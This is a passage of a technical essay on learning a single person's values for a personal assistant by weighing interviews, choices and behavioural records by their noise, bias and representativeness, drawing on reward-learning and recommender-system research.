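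The asymmetry holds more generally. Whatever β the developer assumes, the true reward makes the best option at least as probable as random choice would. But Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken choice falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so each mistake counts more heavily against the true reward. They also state that if a person never errs, the true reward is a best fit for any β. The case for caution doesn't depend on this claim, which is too strong because a reward that exaggerates the gap between the chosen option and the rest fits even better.

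They advise developers who cannot estimate β well to err on the low side. In their simulations, however, a low β led to larger errors in the sizes of the rewards, even when the resulting behaviour was just as good. It also led the system to ask for the wrong feedback when comparisons were more reliable than it assumed. Ana's streams also compete for influence, so if the developer lowers β for the interview alone, the noisier streams gain influence, with much the same effect as overestimating their β. To be cautious, the developer has to lower β for all the streams together, which makes the estimate depend more on the prior.

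### More types, and wrong assumptions about their noise

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a kind of situation) and preferences between two descriptions. Comparisons, the standard choice for training language models, had no general advantage. Both kinds of description usually led to the best behaviour, though demonstrations worked better in one swimming task. Increasing the noise reduced the correlation between learned and true rewards more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions.

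This is mildly encouraging for interviews, where people mostly describe kinds of situations. But the simulation produced its descriptions by averaging the true reward over clusters of similar moments, and Ana has no such average to consult when she says how much she values evenings at home.

Types of feedback differ not only in noise but also in how far they can narrow down the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares them on this, assuming that people never make mistakes. With five queries of each type, demonstrations narrowed the reward most, because each one shows that the person prefers it to every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed it further than demonstrations, corrections or stops. Ana's choice of a Saturday plan shows that she prefers it to the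 other plans, but not how she ranks the others, whereas comparisons can eventually rank them all. A developer with only a few records from Ana could therefore learn most from a plan she made herself, while one who can question her for months could learn more from comparisons.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, built a system that learns one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops by multiplying their probabilities. Nobody has to set a weight for each type by hand, but the system still needs assumptions about how noisy each type is. In one grid task it scored 100, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about optimal, while averaging four separately learned rewards scored 54.9. Baur and colleagues then tested the system with a β that was too high for comparisons and demonstrations, no allowance for extra noise in ratings, and, for stops, a wrong assumption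 about how readily the person would intervene.

| Type with the wrong assumption | Score alone, right assumption | Score alone, wrong assumption | Score with all four types, wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59.2 | 46.9 | 90.3 |
| Demonstrations | 80.4 | 15.0 | 38.1 |
| Ratings | 41.1 | 29.6 | 100 |
| Stops | 84.1 | 29.0 | 100 |
| All four | – | – | 43.2 |

These are averages of only ten runs, but the pattern was similar in the other grid tasks. The other types of feedback made up for a wrong β for comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for demonstrations. Each run contained one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, so giving the demonstration too much weight was enough to undo the benefit of the other 384 records. In Ana's case, an accurate β may matter most for a small stream that the developer regards as especially trustworthy, such as the interview.

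Combining types of feedback also did not always help. In a lunar-landing task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and all four types together scored 93.5. All of this feedback was simulated, so the formulas could describe its noise.

### What tests with language models measure

Work on language models has mostly measured the reliability of different annotators rather than of different types of feedback. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) includes a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each annotator a coefficient from 0 (random labels) to 1 (ideal labels). *RE-PO* (2025) learned a reliability for each of the 227 annotators in a preference dataset. Most were close to 1, but a tail of annotators scored much lower, and the method gave their labels less weight. Changing the initial reliability assumption did not remove the tail. *Reliability-Aware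 LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability together with the true preferences, in a way meant to avoid penalising annotators who labelled many close calls.

These methods assume that all annotators are trying to report the same preferences. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority then looks unreliable, even if they report their own values perfectly. If a developer used such a method to estimate Ana's β, the estimate would partly measure how closely her values match the majority's.

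*CleanRM* (2026) points out that noise also varies from record to record. People mostly agree that a reply which breaks an explicit instruction is worse, but they disagree about whether practical help is better than sympathy. The method uses a few clean labels to correct for noise in many others. For a model of one person, though, a record of Ana choosing between help and sympathy may be more valuable, because her values can differ from other people's on that question. A developer should give it a low weight only if Ana herself answers such questions inconsistently.

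*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) comes closest to combining types of feedback from a single user. Its system helps someone find a language model that suits them by learning from their choices between models and from short remarks such as "I need a cheap model". The remarks have more influence when the models' current scores are further apart, up to a cap that also rises with the spread of the scores. The cap is a sensible precaution, but a designer chose how steeply it rises without measuring how reliable the user's remarks are. None of these studies fits separate values of β to one person's interview, choices and behaviour.

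### Estimating β when the true reward is unknown

Ghosal and colleagues could calibrate β because they told people which reward to pursue. A developer could ask Ana to choose replies as if she put family first, but that would measure how well she plays a role. Without a known reward, the developer can estimate only the product of β and the gap in reward from her choices. Doubling every gap and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes β as unidentifiable without a calibration reward.

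The ratio of β between two streams is easier to find, and it matters most when the developer weighs one stream against another. Suppose Ana takes the family-friendly option in 88% of her leisurely choices and 62% of her hurried ones, on the same kind of trade-off. The log-odds are about 2 and 0.5. Each equals that stream's β times the same unknown gap in value between the options, so β is about four times as high for the leisurely choices, whatever the gap is. This works only if both sets of choices reflect the same values and differ just in random noise.

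To estimate β, the developer has to fix the scale of the reward. Ghosal and colleagues suggest calculating how probable Ana's choices are under every possible reward for each candidate β, averaging these probabilities according to the prior, and keeping the β with the highest average. Suppose the two hypotheses from earlier, with gaps of +1 and −1, are equally likely. If eight of Ana's ten choices go the same way, the best β is about 1.4, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance which way is right. If the choices split five to five, the best β is 0. More consistent choices therefore imply a higher β, but its size depends on the assumption that the gap is 1.

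With many streams and possible rewards, a developer can estimate everything together by alternating between the two unknowns:

1. Start with the same β for every stream and fit the reward.
2. Raise β for streams in which Ana's choices mostly match the fitted reward, and lower it for the rest.
3. Refit the reward using the new values, rescale it to a fixed spread, and repeat until the estimates settle.

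In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use a method of this kind for crowdworkers, with one β per worker. On about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older, the method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for a model that treated all workers alike. On a smaller set of reading passages, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%. The advantage grew when the researchers added spammers, up to 44% of all workers, but shrank in simulations with sparse data.

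For Ana, the method could easily confirm its own starting point. Her 3,000 behavioural records would dominate the first fit, so the reward would match her behaviour and the interview would look noisy. The next round would then lower the interview's β further. To help prevent this, the developer could ask Ana to review a few important choices carefully, treat the confirmed answers as nearly free of noise, and judge every stream against them.

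Streams with little data need a further safeguard. If Ana has stopped the assistant four times, always for the same reason, the best-fitting β for stops is infinite. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which estimates the reliability of people who label emotions, handles this by adding a prior centred on about 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, which keeps estimates based on few answers away from both extremes. Another option, described in the survey, is to assume that people follow the formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. A single choice between two options can then shift the odds by a factor of at most 19, however high β is.

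### Combining Ana's interview and choices

When records are scores on a common scale, the equivalent of β is the variance, the average squared distance between a record and the truth. Inverse-variance weighting, which gives each record the weight 1/variance, produces the most precise weighted average if the errors are independent and average zero. The formula for choices is equivalent to Ana comparing rewards with a random error whose variance is proportional to 1/β², so doubling β corresponds to quadrupling the weight.

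Suppose each of Ana's interview answers has a variance of 4, and each of her choices between replies, once converted to a score, has a variance of 12. One answer then counts as much as three choices.

| Stream | Records | Average score | Variance per record | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview answers | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20 / 4 = 5 |
| Choices between replies | 120 | 6 | 12 | 120 / 12 = 10 |

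The estimate is (5 × 7 + 10 × 6) / 15 = 6.3, with a standard error of about 0.26. The choices still have two-thirds of the weight, because there are six times as many of them. The exact variances matter little here, since the two streams nearly agree. The estimate would be 6.1 if the true variance of the choices were 4, and 6.7 if it were 48.

Metz and colleagues tried a related rule, weighting each feedback type's predictions by the inverse of the model's uncertainty about them. The combination matched the best single type in one walking task but did no better than the average type in another. They measured uncertainty by how much predictions differed between versions of the reward model, which shows where a model has too little data. But versions trained on the same misleading feedback can make nearly the same predictions, so the rule does not replace an estimate of how noisy the feedback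 is.

Under inverse-variance weighting, noisy records can dominate the estimate if there are enough of them. Suppose the developer adds Ana's 3,000 behavioural records and gives each a variance of 100, 25 times that of an interview answer. Together, the records still get two-thirds of the total weight, and the estimate falls from 6.3 to 4.1. This is correct only if the errors in the records are independent and average zero.

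Even a slight correlation between errors can greatly reduce the weight that data should get. If the errors in Ana's 120 choices have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because she made most of them when she was tired, the total weight of the choices should be 1.4 instead of 10, and the estimate from the interview and choices becomes 6.8. A developer can correct for this by estimating the correlation. Bias is harder to deal with because it does not make the records disagree. If Ana wanted to sound like a devoted parent and this made every interview answer a point too high, the estimate should have been 6.0, and a longer interview would only have made the developer more confident in the wrong number.

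## Behaviour and quick reactions that misstate what a person values

Noise is error that varies from record to record and averages to zero, so more records reduce its effect. Averaging doesn't remove bias, which is an error that many records share. The golf photos in Woodward's example are biased evidence because they all have the same cause, and a thousand more would only increase the assistant's confidence that the user loves golf.

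Much of Ana's behaviour has shared causes of this kind. Her employer sets her hours, and her phone notifies her of work email but not of free evenings. Lowering β would not fix the problem, because β describes how random her choices are, not whether they are biased in one direction.

### A cap on the weight of a biased stream

Suppose the developer trusts Ana's 3,000 behavioural records more than before and gives each a variance of 30 instead of 100. If their errors are pure noise, the stream has a total weight of 3,000 / 30 = 100, and her score is 3.4. It was 4.1 with a variance of 100, and 6.3 without the behavioural records. To allow for bias, the developer adds a second variance that all the records share:

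total weight of a stream = 1 / (b + v/n)

Here n is the number of records, v is the noise variance of each record, and b is the bias variance, which expresses how far off the whole stream might be. If b is 4, the stream's average could easily be 2 points too high or too low.

| Stream | Average score | Total weight, noise only | Total weight, with b = 4 for behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview answers | 7 | 5 | 5 |
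| Choices between replies | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Behavioural records | 3 | 100 | 0.25 |
| **Estimate for Ana** | | **3.4** | **6.3** |

The noise in 3,000 records adds only 0.01 to the stream's variance, so the bias variance, b, determines nearly all of the stream's weight. However many records the developer collects, their total weight can't exceed 1/b, or 0.25, which is the weight of a single interview answer. Thirty records would already have a total weight of 0.2.

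The developer cannot tell how large b is from the behavioural records alone, because records that were all 3 points too low would agree with each other just as well as accurate ones. The behavioural average is 3.3 points below the estimate from the interview and choices. That gap is about twelve times the standard error that noise would produce, so at least one stream must be biased, but the gap doesn't show which one. To find out, the developer needs an anchor, a signal whose relation to Ana's values they already know.

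### Interpreting many behaviours with one anchor

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) work out how strongly clicks, replies and other behaviours indicate that a user values something. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and rely on a single anchor, Twitter's "See less often" button, which they assume users never press on a tweet they value.

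For example, suppose Ana's assistant sends her suggestions with a "not for me" button, and the developer assumes that she values half of them. She presses the button on 10% of all suggestions and never on one she values, so she presses it on 20% of those she does not value. Among the suggestions she opens, she presses it on 6%. If opening a suggestion does not itself affect whether she presses the button, she does not value 6/20, or 30%, of the suggestions she opens. The developer can therefore estimate, without asking her, that she values the other 70%.

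The full method has five steps:

1. Choose the anchor and fix the probability that a user values an item after using it, which is zero for "See less often".
2. Draw a diagram (a Bayesian network) of which behaviours depend on which. A Twitter user has to click or open a notification before replying to the tweet, for example.
3. Estimate how often users click or open the items they value and the ones they do not. Milli, Belli and Hardt compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that users valued none of them, with ones an algorithm had picked, assuming that users valued half. If users opened 10% of the random notifications and 20% of the picked ones, they must open 30% of the notifications they value.
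4. Solve a set of linear equations for how often users press the anchor, with and without having clicked or opened first, on items they value and items they do not.
5. Use those rates to infer how each other behaviour relates to value, and then calculate the probability that a user values an item given everything they did with it.

The method needs three assumptions about the anchor. It must carry information about value whatever else the user did. It must not influence the other behaviours, which is plausible for a button that people press last. Once someone has pressed it, their earlier clicks or opens must add no further information about value. Step 3 also assumes that people treat valued items the same way whether an algorithm or chance selected them. The paper recommends care here because an algorithm trained to attract clicks will get more of them for reasons other than value.

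Milli, Belli and Hardt fitted the model to three days of notifications, covering millions of users. They tried three versions of the diagram, with very different results for the probability that a user values a tweet after a given behaviour:

| Behaviour | Behaviours linked only through value | Diagram includes required steps | "See less often" also depends on clicking and opening |
|---|---|---|---|
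| Clicking the notification | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Clicking a link | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The zeros in the simplest version were originally negative probabilities, a clear sign that its assumptions were false, and the researchers set them to zero. In the middle version, most behaviours seemed to lower the probability that the user valued the tweet below the assumed 50%, because people often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and only then press "See less often".

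The same effect can occur with Ana's suggestions. Suppose she usually has to open a suggestion to tell that it is no use, so she presses the button on 40% of the unwanted suggestions she opens. That is 12% of all the suggestions she opens. A developer who still used the overall rate of 20% for unwanted suggestions would divide 12% by 20% and conclude that 60% of opened suggestions are unwanted, when the true figure is still 30%.

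The final version also picked up combinations that would be hard to set by hand. Long activity in the app after opening a notification from the home screen implied a 91% chance that the user valued the notification. The same activity after a click from inside the app implied a 64% chance, presumably because the user was already there for other reasons.

The researchers judged the model by whether results like these looked sensible, and they changed the diagram when the results did not. They had no separate measure of value, such as a survey, though they recommend one. The probabilities also depend on the assumption that users value half of what they see. If Ana valued 80% of her suggestions, the figure for opened ones in the first example would be 88% instead of 70%. This matters if the developer wants to know how much a click should count relative to an interview answer, but not for ranking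 tweets, because the order of the behaviours stays the same.

Few signals are good anchors for what a person values. Milli, Belli and Hardt point out that people used Twitter's favourite button to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, as well as to show that they liked something. Purchase records are no more reliable. Venkatachary warns that Google's assistant often treats a transaction as a completed action, and may recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. Explicit corrections are more promising, provided the system registers them. According to the same paper, a user who says they don't usually eat steak may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

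Ana, on her own, will also click any such button far fewer times than millions of Twitter users did together. Her developer would probably have to learn what a click means from many people and assume that Ana clicks for the same reasons.

### Faithfulness, noise and manipulation

Most platforms use a simpler method than a Bayesian network: they predict how likely a user is to click, like or share an item, multiply each prediction by a weight that employees have chosen, and add up the results. Those weights can be badly chosen. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of a like, and it later found internal evidence linking the high weight on angry reactions to more misinformation and toxicity.

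*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) derives what the weights should be in a simple model. Two producers each offer an item to one user, who would value one item more on reflection. For each behaviour, the system's prediction is the sum of the item's true value, a bias specific to that behaviour and item, random error, and whatever the producer has added by manipulation.

Three properties of a behaviour matter. Its faithfulness to value is the average gap between its predictions for the better and worse items, before any manipulation. Its noise is the variance of the prediction, which tends to be high for behaviours with little data. Its resistance to strategy is how hard it is for a producer to get more of the behaviour without improving the item. Clicks, for instance, have low resistance because misleading titles are easy to write.

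The user wants the better item to come first as often as possible. The weights that achieve this are:

weight of a behaviour ∝ faithfulness / variance

Suppose likes have a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, while clicks have a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. Clicks should then get twice the weight of likes, even though they are half as faithful. The system ranks the better item first 98% of the time with these weights, 96% if it weights likes and clicks in proportion to faithfulness alone, and 92% if it ignores clicks.

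The formula does not include how hard a behaviour is to manipulate, because manipulation is equally hard for both producers, so they put equal effort into it and the effects cancel. That effort still leaves the producers worse off, so they do better when the weights favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate. Noise affects them less predictably, because manipulation gains them little both when the ranking is nearly random and when it is nearly certain. So a behaviour that is faithful and precise but easy to manipulate deserves a high weight from the user's point of view and a lower one from the producers'.

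The cancelling can easily fail, though. An assistant reading Ana's inbox will find urgent subject lines in emails from shops but not in those from friends, so her developer should lower the weight of email opens for her sake as well.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the formula on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, using counts of six reactions for each link. They set the value of a "love" reaction at 1 and the value of every other reaction at its correlation with "love". For each month of 2017, they estimated the weights and used them to rank the next month's most viewed links. Accounting for noise moved weight from likes to "wow" reactions. The resulting rankings contained more value than rankings based on faithfulness alone or on Facebook's actual weights. They also contained less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites.

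The gain in value is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers decided what counted as value. Misinformation and site quality are better tests, since neither went into the weights. The experiment also covered only users, so it did not measure how producers would respond.

A more basic weakness of the formula in Ana's case is that it assumes every behaviour favours the better option on average, or that the developer knows to reverse the ones that don't. Under that assumption, a behaviour that only weakly reflects what a person values should get nearly all the weight once there is enough data to predict it almost perfectly. By the same reasoning, 3,000 behavioural records pulled Ana's score down to 3.4. The cap is safer if the developer doesn't know which way a data stream is biased.

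### What people engage with and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people express when asked. Most of the evidence on how far the two diverge comes from social media.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the site's algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as replies and retweets. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

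Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with its algorithmic feed than with a chronological one. Yet the users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and its political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Engagement was therefore a passable guide to users' preferences overall but misled on politics. This suggests that a single bias correction for a whole stream of data is too crude. Ana's clicks, for example, might show fairly well which restaurants she likes but be a poor record of how she ranks family and work.

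*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, using the same set of 19 values as Poole and Jahanbakhsh. It then estimated which values the posts in each person's feed expressed. The figures below are average rank correlations with people's own stated values, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

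| What the researchers compared with stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The posts available from the accounts people followed had a correlation of 0.30 with what people said they valued. Following, liking and reposting were thus somewhat related to those stated values, while replying was almost unrelated to them. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to confront a view they reject. They also cite code that Twitter released in 2023, in which a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

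The evidence on replies is thin, since the engagement data had only 961 labelled events from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. The study also did not test whether confrontation causes the mismatch. Still, the evidence casts doubt on the 93% the anchor model gave to replies. A developer fitting a model to Ana should not assume that the messages she answers at length are about what matters most to her.

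In a smaller experiment, reported in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), young American adults had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them naturally. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but they had not engaged more with such posts while scrolling.

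The final analysis covered only 20 people, and the researchers had deliberately excluded anyone without a gap. Before that exclusion, 34 of the 38 remaining people had a gap, but the test was easy to meet because it only required engaging with a kind of low-quality news to which the person later gave at most one coin. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had brought them a flood of similar ones.

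### Reasons to doubt what people say

None of this proves that statements are correct. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements, because people's answers may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the questioner wants to hear. Ana's wish to sound like a devoted parent could make her interview overstate how much she values parenting, even as her long office hours make her behaviour understate it.

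It is hard to keep self-image from influencing what people say in an interview. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this influence by having participants design a feed for a fictional person. The sources participants chose were more reliable and credible than those in a feed ranked by engagement. But people may want something different for themselves than what they think is good for a stranger, so using this technique with Ana would replace one bias with another.

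Considered answers can also contain preferences that many people would call biases. When Milli, Carroll and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by that user's answers, the new feed was less angry and less partisan. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and the share of tweets attacking that side barely changed. The users may value loyalty to their own side. A developer can't tell from the answers alone whether to correct for this preference or respect it.

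Statements also tend to be vague. "Family comes first" does not settle whether Ana should take a weekend shift to pay for a family holiday. More specific questions avoid this but take more effort to answer. Kim and colleagues note that nobody can rate every item they encounter, and that ratings of a few items are hard to generalise. People also get tired. Milli, Carroll and colleagues used attention checks but could not rule out that fatigue affected answers about roughly twenty tweets. *Compass* (2026) adds that building a feed entirely from stated preferences takes significant work and loses the benefits of learning from behaviour.

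In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, a 2026 study, participants compared a standard feed with one built from an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview-based feed 40% of the time and the standard feed 38% of the time, and had no preference in the other 22%. They felt more strongly about the interview-based feed, both for and against, than about a feed they had specified through a structured form. This suggests that an interview can capture something important about a person or get it badly wrong.

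Casual messages avoid some of the self-presentation of an interview but introduce other errors. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month, then used a language model to predict their answers to the 57-item values questionnaire. The predictions matched moderately well, but the model systematically overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants also complained that it read too much into what they happened to mention. If a developer finds the same average error across many users, they can subtract it, and the bias variance then only has to account for how much the error differs from person to person.

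The cap should therefore apply to statements too. If the developer gives Ana's interview and her choices a bias variance of 1 each, and keeps 4 for behaviour, their total weights become 0.83, 0.91 and 0.25. Her score changes only from 6.3 to 6.0, but its standard error rises from 0.26 to 0.71. The earlier standard error was too low because the calculation assumed that twenty answers from one interview had independent errors.

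### Asking again after the event

Another weakness of quick reactions is that people give them before they know how things turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension built to find out whether people judge a chatbot's answer differently later. It works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and covers nine topics in which an answer might lead to action, such as travel, shopping and homework.

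After a conversation on one of these topics, BITE asks the user to rate the answer on five-point scales for qualities such as trust and relevance. It then checks the user's Gmail for rough evidence of a related event. If an email is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel confirmation after a discussion of hotels, BITE shows the original exchange and asks for a new rating. It also asks the user to share their browsing history from the time in between.

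Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, an average of 44 hours apart. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations.

| Rating | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

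Most changes on every scale were for the worse. Interviews with the participants suggested some reasons. One had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Another followed a recipe that was confusing and made less food than expected. But one participant, who had since read several papers for a school project, raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy.

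Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five scales tested, that result could easily be due to chance. The later ratings are not necessarily better. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight could have influenced them and that repeated questions may have made people more critical than usual. An email is also weak evidence that the person acted on the answer, and BITE measures opinions of answers rather than measuring values directly.

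The design is still useful because pairs of judgements let the developer measure bias. Suppose the developer picks 25 of Ana's behavioural records at random, waits until the events are well past, and asks her to score each choice again by what she thinks mattered most. Her considered scores are 3 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3. The developer can then raise the behavioural average from 3 to 6. The correction has a variance of 3²/25, or 0.36, which replaces the bias variance of 4. This raises the stream's total weight from 0.25 to 2.7, as much as about eleven interview answers, whereas another three million records without such a check would have added almost nothing.

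This treats Ana's considered judgement as the standard, so any bias in it passes into the corrected behaviour. If she rates herself a point too high in both the interview and the review, her interview answers and corrected behaviour will agree because they share the same error. The developer should therefore also keep the original behavioural average, since the corrected one is no longer an independent check on what she says.

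## Records from unrepresentative situations and from other people

Even if every record about Ana is accurate, the estimate of her values can still be wrong if most of the records come from one part of her life. Data collected mainly from her work laptop, for example, contain little about her weekends. The representativeness factor in each record's weight corrects for this. Records borrowed from other people raise the same problem, because their lives only partly resemble Ana's.

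### Importance weights

Suppose the developer has 1,000 records of Ana's choices, 900 from work and 100 from the rest of her life. She is awake for about 112 hours a week and works for 45 of them, so the developer decides that work should count for 40%. The average they want is:

target average = Σ q(s) · m(s)

Here q(s) is the share that situation s should have, and m(s) is Ana's average score in that situation. A plain average of the records uses p(s), the share of records from situation s, instead of q(s). Multiplying each record's score by q(s)/p(s), called its importance weight, corrects this because p(s) · q(s)/p(s) = q(s).

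| Situation | Records | Observed share | Target share | Weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 900 | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 3 |
| Everything else | 100 | 10% | 60% | 6 | 7 |

The plain average is 3.4 and the weighted average is 5.4, but weighting reduces precision. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 3,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/3,778, about 265. Another 900 records from work would raise it only to 271, while another 100 from outside work would raise it to 506.

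Developers often cap large weights to limit the loss of effective sample size. With a cap of 3, Ana's effective sample size would be 455, but her life outside work would count for 43% instead of 60%, and the estimate would drop to 4.7.

The calculation assumes that the 100 records are typical of Ana's life outside work. If most of them come from one beach holiday, a weight of 6 magnifies that holiday's influence on the model. Dividing her life into finer categories would expose the problem, but some categories would then have only a few records and very large weights.

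Choosing the target share also takes judgement, since it could be based on Ana's waking hours or on the questions she will ask the assistant. If it is based on her questions and 70% of them concern work, the estimate is 4.2. The developer could avoid the choice by keeping separate estimates for work and home, which would be 3 and 7 whatever the weights. But a value is supposed to hold across many situations, so a four-point gap is a reason to check whether Ana's job leaves her few family-friendly options.

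### Situations missing from the records

Weighting can't make up for a situation that has no records, because the formula would divide by zero. Suppose Ana has never cared for a sick parent while using the assistant, and the developer thinks such situations should count for 10% of the average. If the estimate for the other 90% is 5.4, the overall average must lie between 4.9 and 5.9, since the missing score is between 0 and 10. That range is tolerable for general advice, but for advice about caring for a sick parent, the score could still be anywhere from 0 to 10.

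Choices can have the same kind of gap. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on teaching robots, writes the reward as a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight. If the two options in each of Ana's past choices were equally good for her parents, the feature for her parents' welfare cancels out of every comparison, and any weight on it fits the data equally well. Earlier work showed that robots can detect such underspecified features from statistical patterns in the teaching data, and the paper proposes using these features to correct the robot's starting assumptions and to direct the person's attention when the robot asks for preferences.

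Ana's developer could do something similar by listing the situations in which she is likely to want advice, counting the records for each, and asking her about those with none. Her answers about a crisis she has never faced will be less reliable than her answers about last Saturday. Until she has answered, the best evidence may come from people who have been through such a crisis.

### Shrinkage towards a group average

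Suppose Ana has given two interview answers with an average of 7, and the average among other users is 5. Her own average is a noisy estimate of her true score, with a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance of one answer and n is the number of answers. The group average is also an estimate of her score, with a variance of τ², which measures how much people's true scores differ from one another. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives:

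weight on personal data = (n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²) = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

The rest of the weight goes to the group average. With σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, two answers get a weight of 2/(2 + 4), or one-third, and the estimate is 5.7. Twenty answers get a weight of 20/24, and the estimate is 6.7. This pull towards the group is called shrinkage. In the general objective, where the prior counted as λ extra records, λ should therefore be σ²/τ², which is 4 here.

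The developer can estimate τ² from other users. If each has given twenty answers, the variance of their personal averages should be τ² + σ²/20. An observed variance of 1.2 would therefore imply that τ² is 1. The answer matters most when Ana has said little:

| Ana's answers (average 7) | People nearly agree (τ² = 0.25) | τ² = 1 | People differ widely (τ² = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
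| 20 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

Data from other people should count for more on questions where people are alike, such as whether honesty matters, than on questions where they differ, such as whether to move abroad for a job.

The formula treats the errors in Ana's answers as pure noise, so enough answers will outweigh any group. Suppose her interview also has the bias variance of 1 from the previous section. The variance of her average is then 1 + 4/20, so her twenty answers get a weight of 0.45 and the estimate is 5.9. With that bias and τ² = 1, an interview can't get more than half the weight, however long it is.

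### Mixing other people's records into the training data

Shrinkage uses only the group's average. A developer who is training a model may want to train on other people's records directly, in which case they minimise a mixture:

α · (average loss on Ana's records) + (1 − α) · (average loss on other people's records)

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, analysed this problem for classifiers, calling the population of interest the target and the other one the source. They put an upper limit on how much worse the trained model can be, for the target, than the best model available. Leaving out some constants and small terms, it is:

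extra error ≤ C · √(α²/n_A + (1 − α)²/n_O) + 2(1 − α) · M

Here n_A and n_O are the numbers of records from Ana and from others, C grows with the flexibility of the model, and M measures the mismatch between the two populations. Relying on Ana's few records alone makes the square root large, but relying on records from others makes the mismatch term large.

If there is no mismatch, the best mixture counts every record equally, whoever it came from. As the mismatch M grows, α should rise. Once Ana has more than (C/2M)² records, the best α is 1, which means ignoring everyone else's records. This threshold does not depend on how many records other people supply. If C were 2 and M were 0.1, the threshold would be 100, so Ana's 120 choices would be better on their own than combined with a million choices from strangers. Ben-David and colleagues also state that their bound is always at least as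 tight as one for training on the target alone or for weighting the two errors equally.

Unlike the bound, shrinkage never discards the group's data completely. They differ because shrinkage minimises the average squared error over many people, whereas the bound limits the worst-case error for one population. The bound is a poor way to choose an exact α, because C is so large for modern language models that the resulting numbers aren't useful.

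M is also hard to measure where it matters most. One part of it is how different the situations are, which the developer can estimate without knowing anyone's choices. Another part is how badly a single model would predict both Ana and the others. If strangers face the same dilemmas as Ana but resolve them differently, the developer can learn this only from her own choices.

The developer can test several values of α on choices held back from training. With 30 of Ana's choices held back, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so testing on many users is a better way to pick α. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues extend the theory to several sources with different numbers of records, which would allow separate weights for, say, other parents and other people in Ana's profession.

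### A person as a combination of shared reward functions

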